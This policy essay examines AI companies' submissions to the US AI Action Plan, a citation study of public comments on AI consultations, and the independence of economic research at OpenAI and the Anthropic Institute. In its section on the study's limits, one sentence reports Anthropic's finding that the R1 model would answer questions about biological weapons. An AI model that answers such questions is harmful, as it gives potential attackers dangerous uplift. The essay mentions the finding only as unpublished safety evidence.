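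### How the forecasts turned out

Only Anthropic estimated when very capable AI would arrive. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does, works alone for hours or weeks, and controls laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. Anthropic wrote in its submission that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, it was more confident and expected that they "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

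By early December 2026, the forecast looks roughly on course but not yet fulfilled. AI agents work alone for hours and operate ordinary software. The best models have arguably reached the standard Anthropic described in mathematics and programming, but that's harder to say for most other disciplines. In Anthropic's records from July, there was no kind of model-building work that Claude did entirely alone. In June, Amodei still thought the "country of geniuses" was another year or two away, which overlaps with the end of the submission's window but falls outside the website's.

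Anthropic also expected dramatic advances over the next two to four years, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview arrived 13 months after the forecast, so advances in cybersecurity came, if anything, sooner than expected. Anthropic's prediction that 2025 would probably bring the first "more visible, large-scale economic effects" was less clearly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap in young workers' employment in August 2025, but overall unemployment was still low at the end of 2026. Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is that training one frontier model will take about five gigawatts of power.

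Neither OpenAI nor Google gave a date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so events can't prove either company wrong about its timing. OpenAI's submission mentions 2030 only as the date by which China's government hopes to overtake America. OpenAI did give officials a trend they could check, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Its example was a 150-fold drop between early 2023 and mid-2024, but a tenfold yearly fall would have produced only about a 30-fold drop over that period. OpenAI cited no source for either number.

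### Which requests appeared in the plan

The plan includes much of what the companies wanted. It promises faster permits for power and data centres, which all three had requested. It also includes OpenAI's suggestion to exempt some AI projects from full environmental reviews and Anthropic's suggestion to use federal land. The plan requires agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. Anthropic had proposed something similar, and any company that sells such models would welcome the requirement.

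On the day the plan was released, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, though some match it only partly. Anthropic had asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys, but the plan has statistical agencies study AI's effect on jobs with data they already collect. OpenAI and Google had asked for a federal override of state laws. The plan instead threatens states' funding, and it promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

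The administration went against Anthropic's position on the H20 chip. It restricted sales to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision shortly before the plan came out. The plan does recommend denying adversaries advanced computing power, so Anthropic could praise that principle while objecting to what the administration was doing that same month. The White House (2025) describes the plan's contents as policy recommendations, and including them in the plan did not make them law.

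### Why a match doesn't prove influence

The administration already held some of these ideas before any company wrote to it. Anthropic's submission commended Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day. OpenAI supported financing ideas "already proposed by this Administration", and Google quoted a speech by Vice President Vance. Companies that want something from officials tend to repeat what the officials already believe, so where a submission matches the administration's position, the White House may have influenced the company.

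Other requests were so common or vague that almost any outcome would satisfy them. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it. In June 2025 the administration renamed it CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The institute kept testing models under its new name, so both companies got what they asked for, but this could have happened even if officials had read neither submission.

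Anthropic praised the plan's support for interpretability research, which aims to explain why a model produces a given output, although it hadn't asked for that support in its submission.

A request that only one company made would be better evidence of influence, but the most distinctive requests mostly didn't make it into the plan. The plan has no target like Anthropic's 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and it doesn't offer OpenAI's proposed exchange of voluntary testing for protection from state laws. These omissions don't prove a lack of influence, because a company could get the same thing later through a meeting or a bill. Even copied sentences would be hard to trace to the company's own staff, since OpenAI and Google both stated that the government could reuse their text "without attribution".

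### Counting the evidence in 2,664 comments

The Action Plan responses show what three companies wrote on one occasion. A November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues examined what kinds of evidence commenters of all sorts supply. They searched the Federal Register for AI consultations and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had each led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The 40 consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers downloaded some of the comments from NITRD's site, so the Action Plan responses are probably included.

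They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files with no readable text, which left 2,664 comments. One of their statistical models covers all 2,664 but includes only 26 consultations, so some of the original 40 seem to have contributed no comments to the final set.

A Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. The researchers wrote separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test the results, they marked up 101 documents by hand. The model found 90% of the sentences marked as containing a citation, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It did about as well on links and footnotes but worse on authors' affiliations, where it found 65%.

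Next, the researchers sorted 26,540 citations into four groups: research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Simple rules, such as recognising a government web address, handled most of them. Claude looked up many of the rest, and the researchers kept only its highly confident answers. They checked 623 of these by hand and found three mistakes. Sorting the commenters by industry was harder. An automated tool assigned the right industry code to 84 of 100 organisations in a test, and the researchers then discarded its less confident answers.

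Long comments contain more citations, so a fair comparison has to allow for length. Tran and colleagues used a regression of roughly this form:

log(expected citations) = constant + effect of commenter type + 1.26 × log(word count)

They also adjusted for which organisation commented and in which consultation, because the same company may comment many times. In this model, a comment twice as long is expected to have about 2.4 times as many citations. The table compares each type of commenter with businesses, for comments of the same length. "Unclear" marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

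| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, relative to business | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.6 (unclear) | 1.2 (unclear) |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Trade association | 6.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
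| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Universities made 2.4 times as many citations in total as businesses (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.3), and civil society groups made 2.3 times as many (1.8 to 3.0). The figure for universities' citations of research articles is less certain, and it is 7.8 in the paper's text but 8.2 in its chart.

Governments, universities and civil society all supplied significantly more research than businesses did, but of those three groups only civil society was clearly ahead on legal sources. Tran and colleagues overstate this in their abstract, where they write that all three supply significantly more of both. Trade associations had the largest lead over businesses in citing legal sources. Since these associations often represent businesses, the researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies write more informally and their associations make the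 legal case.

Tran and colleagues use Pielke's terms to classify businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers. Their data only weakly support this classification because, as they acknowledge, the data don't record which policies a comment supports. Citation counts also don't measure how fairly a comment describes the options, since a campaign group could cite thirty papers that all favour the same law. The counts do show that businesses cite less evidence, so officials have to take more of their claims on trust.

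### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters do, because earlier research had found this pattern in food companies' submissions on public health. They counted both links to a commenter's own website and papers by its staff as self-citations. About half of business comments contained at least one. Universities had twice the odds of citing themselves that businesses did, and government bodies nearly three times, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

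Of 779 commenters, 38 organisations accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The paper doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is among the ten businesses.

The Action Plan submissions give a rough idea of what evidence these companies cite. Five of the eight sources in Anthropic's footnotes come from the company or its chief executive, compared with four of the nine sources that OpenAI links to and three of Google's fifteen. Only one of the 32 sources is an academic journal article, a 2013 paper on patents that Google cites. The three companies therefore fit the general pattern for businesses.

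When businesses did cite their own research papers, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. Preprints made up 42% of all research citations, and no type of commenter used them significantly more than businesses did. Because the field moves so fast, waiting for peer review would often mean sending officials old results.

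Tran and colleagues found that universities' own papers made up 40% of the research universities cited, against about 16% for businesses. These figures contradict their discussion, where they write that businesses refer to their own research most often.

### What the study can't see

A count of citations misses much of what makes a frontier lab useful to officials. Anthropic's finding that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons is not counted because the company gave no source for it, but such a result can matter without being published by a university. The study also leaves out reports attached to a comment, so a company that sent a two-page letter with a hundred-page report would appear to have supplied very little evidence.

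"Business" is also a broad category, covering any company that commented on AI, and the results could differ for the few that build frontier models.

Private meetings, briefings, hearings and phone calls are also missing. A company with good access may present its best evidence there and submit only a short written comment, while a university that can't get a meeting has more reason to put everything in writing. Some of the gap between companies and universities may therefore reflect this difference in access.

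The study doesn't measure whether anyone was persuaded. Many of the consultations haven't led to a rule, so the comments often can't be compared with an outcome. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to protect themselves in court. Even if the Action Plan had quoted Anthropic by name, that would not have shown that Anthropic changed the plan.

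### Comments, interviews and safety claims

One theory of capture, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments. They conclude that comments alone don't seem to be the means of capture, not that AI policy is free of it.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts to learn how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials think the problem is, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academics, and nine mentioned managing information, for example by controlling what officials get to see. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people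 in the industry.

These are the opinions of a small group of experts, who could be wrong about what influences officials. Agenda-setting got 15 mentions, but the number of mentions doesn't measure how powerful a tactic is. Still, the experts know about meetings and relationships that no database of comments contains. Their answers are mostly compatible with Tran and colleagues' results, since a company that can set the agenda in person has little need for citations in its written comments. The two studies come closest to conflicting on how companies manage information. A company can do this by flooding officials with information or by withholding it, and a lack of citations is evidence only against flooding.

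In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) view safety work itself with suspicion, examining privacy tools, measures against bias, model evaluations and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's own devices. It can protect privacy, but a company could also use it to argue that a data protection law doesn't apply. According to Tran and colleagues, the paper argues that technical safety claims can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

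All three papers treat companies' technical expertise as a source of power over policy, but they disagree about what better evidence would do. Tran and colleagues treat a comment as more helpful to officials when it cites more sources from a wider range of authors. In Yew and Judge's view, a well-documented safety test could do more harm than an unsupported opinion if it convinced officials that they didn't need a law.

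The Action Plan submissions give Yew and Judge some support. OpenAI's bargain would have replaced binding state rules with voluntary testing. Google asked for voluntary evaluations and an override of state laws. It also wanted policy to follow technical standards such as ISO 42001, for which it cited its own cloud division's compliance page. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It used its test results to argue that government should build its own capacity to test models, and should make testing compulsory if the evidence showed critical risks. Officials can apply the same check to any submission by asking whether the company offers a safety measure in addition to a binding rule or in place of one.

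## Who decides what company researchers publish: OpenAI's economists and the Anthropic Institute

AI companies choose which of their findings officials get to see. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two people had left its economics team over this. Three months later, Anthropic combined several research teams into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, and promised candid reporting. At both companies, it matters who can block a study's publication and whether outsiders would notice.

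### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Economics researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR. According to eWeek's summary of WIRED's report, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other summaries are harsher. Gizmodo says the team was already pretty much functioning as the advocacy arm, and Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* compares the team to a propaganda arm. Only eWeek quotes Cunningham's own words, so its milder version is probably closest to what he wrote.

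Some of the story is well documented. Cunningham, a named researcher, did leave OpenAI. WIRED saw a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff afterwards, and a spokesperson replied on the record. But WIRED got the farewell message through its sources, and the main allegation comes from unnamed insiders and experts. They said that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote good news. One economist who had worked with the company told WIRED that it increasingly published work glorifying its own technology.

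None of the three summaries identifies a study that OpenAI blocked or rewrote. Without an example, it's hard to tell suppression from an ordinary argument about whether a paper was good enough. Landymore suggests that OpenAI's September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT was suspiciously positive, but Cunningham co-wrote it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the research covers possible disruptions as well as benefits. Kwon told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions". Neither reply rules out the allegation, because a company can hire more economists and still become more selective about what they publish.

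### Why Miles Brundage left

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications went through so many kinds of review, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and still thought it reasonable for a company to have some, but they had "become too much" for him.

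He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from anyone with a financial interest. He had also already told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought the company needed to do.

Brundage's account is evidence that researchers were finding it hard to publish policy work at OpenAI a year before Cunningham left, though Brundage doesn't accuse the company of burying bad news. At about the time Brundage left, OpenAI moved the economists from his team to Chatterji, who by late 2025 reportedly answered to the head of global affairs.

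### What OpenAI's economists have published since

The team has published quite a lot since the dispute. In April 2026 it released *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both "overstating immediate disruption" and "understating long-run impact". According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), the report found that AI could in theory handle 90% of tasks in the occupations at highest risk, but that workers there were using it for less than a quarter of those tasks. Morningstar reports that OpenAI's economist thought at least some of the jobs in the study were more likely to be reorganised or to grow than to be lost outright.

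These conclusions suit a company that sells ChatGPT, but they may also be right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, also found that AI's effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". A better reason for caution is that the OpenAI report combines evidence with the company's policy ideas, presenting OpenAI's own industrial policy paper as part of the company's work on the transition.

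In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reported that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that their jobs could broaden as a result. The company filed the report under "Global Affairs" on its website. In October it released downloadable data, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). The data cover consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, and researchers can match them to other economic statistics. This is an improvement, because economists who suspect OpenAI of choosing favorable topics can now use the data to study less favorable ones.

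In August, OpenAI also launched *Intelligence Age*, an essay series for what it calls independent voices. In the October essay, *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will leave workers with less control and widen differences in pay. Both manage teams at OpenAI, so calling them independent is questionable, but they state that the views are theirs and not the company's.

### How Anthropic set up its institute

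Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Institute combines the Frontier Red Team with two other teams, Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic also announced two new economists. Anton Korinek came on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the same ChatGPT study as Cunningham.

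In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda with four areas:

- **Economic diffusion** covers who adopts AI and what happens to jobs. One question is how people will become experts if AI does the junior work that used to train them.
- **Threats and resilience** includes whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.
- **AI systems in the wild** is about AI's effects on people and institutions, such as what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models.
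- **AI-driven R&D** covers AI's role in building better AI, and who should be able to slow that process down.

The answers to some of these questions could cost Anthropic money. For example, the agenda covers whether AI companies, working with government, could control how quickly AI spreads through particular industries, and whether the public would benefit. If both answers are yes, Anthropic would have a reason to sell less Claude in some of those industries.

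Keeping the Institute separate from Sarah Heck's Public Policy team distinguishes research from advocacy more clearly than having economists answer to the head of global affairs. But Clark has done policy advocacy too, including public criticism of New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and as a co-founder he presumably has a large financial stake in the company. The Institute also isn't meant to be a detached observer, since it aims to influence Anthropic's decisions.

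Anthropic's promises on publication are mostly about which subjects the Institute will cover. The Institute promises to release more detailed data from Anthropic's Economic Index, and to do so more often. It also promises research on where society most needs to prepare for new threats, and more information on how AI tools have sped up the company's own work. It says it will report "candidly about what we're learning", but it doesn't commit to publishing every study it finishes or say who settles a disagreement between a researcher and an executive.

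### What the Institute's teams have published

Since March 2026 their publications have included:

- interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about what they want and fear from AI
- a review of the evidence on retraining programmes, written with an independent researcher, David Roodman
- figures on how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude leads
- a model of the US economy in 2030
- a study of employment at Anthropic itself

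The last two contain the most obviously awkward results. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. But if growth is faster than any in economic history, wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers, who are the people most likely to use Claude at work.

The employment study, by Wilmers and colleagues, draws on personnel records, data on AI use, staff surveys and 17 in-depth interviews. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, junior staff fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an internal April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues also concede that no single company can fix the wider shortage of entry-level jobs.

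Junior staff also fell from 21% to 14% of the technical workforce, but their number may have grown, because the whole company tripled in size over the past year. If the technical workforce also tripled, a department of 100 people with 21 juniors would have grown to 300 people with 42 juniors.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic's study of AI and hiring read like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares". The Guardian expected Anthropic to list on the stock market as soon as November. Posada also objected that no outside auditor had assessed the study. Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

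Posada's first objection is good and applies well beyond this study. Almost any finding about jobs can help an AI company. If a study finds that AI replaces junior staff, investors learn that the product is powerful, and if it finds that AI doesn't, politicians have less reason to restrict the technology. So a finding that sounds bad for workers isn't, by itself, strong evidence that the researchers are independent. A finding that contradicts what their own company has been saying is better evidence.

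In a July essay, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he didn't expect a noticeable one within the next year. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory's essay undercuts the size and speed of that scenario, although McCrory agrees that hiring of young people has softened in jobs exposed to AI. The essay appeared a month after Anthropic had asked the government to prepare for mass unemployment, and McCrory was still speaking publicly as chief economist in September.

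Anthropic has also shown smaller signs of openness. Its economists swapped the labels on two groups of workers in a chart in their March paper on unemployment, then publicly corrected the mistake, according to TechInformed. The company also published a study of its own engineers, reporting that some get fewer chances to mentor or collaborate because colleagues now take their questions to Claude (Anthropic).

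The best-documented example from Anthropic is its August risk report. The public version made the speed-up in the company's research sound smaller than the private version did. The public learned of this difference only because METR had staff inside the company.

### Five tests of independence

The answers below are based on what the companies have made public or journalists have reported, so "unknown" may mean that a company has a good rule but hasn't published it.

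| Test | OpenAI's economists | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves release? | The company had a publication review in 2024, and the chief economist reportedly answered to the head of global affairs in 2025. Who has the final say is unknown. | Clark runs the Institute. Who has the final say is unknown. |
| Does the company announce studies before it knows the results? | No known public list of planned studies | It publishes its questions, but no known list of planned studies with methods and dates |
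| Do outsiders get the data? | They can download totals, but not conversations | They can download totals, and three groups have designed their own studies |
| Who funds the researchers and can dismiss them? | OpenAI. Any special protection is unknown. | Anthropic. Any special protection is unknown. |
| Have unwelcome results appeared? | Few clear cases since the dispute | Several, though some may also appeal to investors |

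Anthropic does somewhat better on the last test and on letting outsiders choose questions. The public knows very little about how either company handles approval and dismissal, which matter most when a result is really damaging.

Announcing studies in advance matters because outsiders can't tell that a study went unpublished if they never knew it existed. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner led a study that checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator against what had appeared in journals. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as clearly negative. Turner could make this comparison because drug companies had to give the regulator their results. No regulator has an equivalent list of AI companies'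 economic studies.

Publishing on a regular schedule makes it harder for a company to withhold unfavorable results. Anthropic promised monthly results from its survey of how people see AI affecting their work, so economists would notice if publication stopped after a bad month. A company can still change its definitions between editions, but readers can see the change and ask why.

Both companies pay their researchers and presumably can dismiss them. Neither Cunningham nor Brundage is known to have said that OpenAI forced them out. Korinek has some protection because he is on leave from a university job he can return to. Chatterji also came from a professorship, joining OpenAI from Duke University. A junior economist with no university post, and perhaps with company shares, has more to lose from an argument with management.

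Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The Trust helped develop the Institute's research agenda, and Anthropic expects the trustees to use the results. The Trust contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith" (Anthropic (2026)), but the report's assessment is the company's own. It's unclear whether the Trust could make Anthropic publish an Institute study that executives wanted to keep private.

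### Is it better to do this research inside?

The main argument for in-house research is access. No outsider could have counted the hours Anthropic's AI agents work, or compared managers' hiring decisions with their use of Claude. In-house researchers may also be able to change what the company does. McCrory wants his team to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson, and a university economist couldn't join that discussion.

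Brundage accepts that he lost access to some information by leaving, but he thought this mattered less than people assume because what labs had in 2024 wasn't far ahead of what the public could use. That argument is weaker now that companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. His other argument has held up better. Warnings about rapid progress often sound like hype when they come from the industry, so a researcher inside a company can be right and still fail to persuade anyone.

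Access to company data also matters more for some questions than others. Some of the most useful evidence on jobs so far has come from payroll records and government surveys, which economists can use without an AI company's permission. But hardly anyone outside the labs has data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. It would therefore make sense for governments to fund outside research on employment and focus their demands for access on what happens inside the companies.

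### Remedies

The companies have made the most progress on sharing data. Anthropic admits in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that labs' analyses often answer the labs' own questions, and it invites more researchers to apply after its first pilot. But outsiders can't use either company's published totals to check how its software classified the original conversations.

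The motor industry has dealt with a similar problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980, so neither side controls its core budget alone. In the 1990s industry groups challenged a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and demanded the data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality, so the institute arranged for a separate team to access the records and redo the analysis. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the result, even though car makers had helped pay for its work.

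AI companies and a government agency could fund a similar body to reclassify a sample of conversations without publishing any of them. Consent would be the main difficulty, because people who ask a chatbot about an illness haven't agreed to join a study. The body could start with users who volunteer, though they may not be typical. Pooled funding helps only if companies can't withdraw their share after a bad result, so they would have to commit the money for several years.

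Mandatory reporting would go further by not letting companies choose whether to publish. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results, whatever they show. Some sponsors have reported late or not at all, so a similar AI law would need somebody to check compliance and impose fines. A law could require the workforce reporting that Anthropic has proposed every quarter, with the same definitions for every company. Mandatory reporting would work less well for open-ended research, because a company could avoid an unwelcome finding by never starting the study.

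An easier reform would be to limit the reasons for which a company can hold back its own economists' work. The Federal Reserve lets staff circulate preliminary papers with a notice that the conclusions are the authors' own, as Carollo and colleagues did. OpenAI already prints a similar notice on its essays. It's unclear whether Anthropic's own researchers are as free to publish as the outside groups in its pilot, whose findings the company could review only on limited grounds. Either company could put these limits in its employment contracts and publish the wording. An outside arbiter could settle disputes, since a company could read "confidential" broadly enough to cover almost anything it would rather not discuss.
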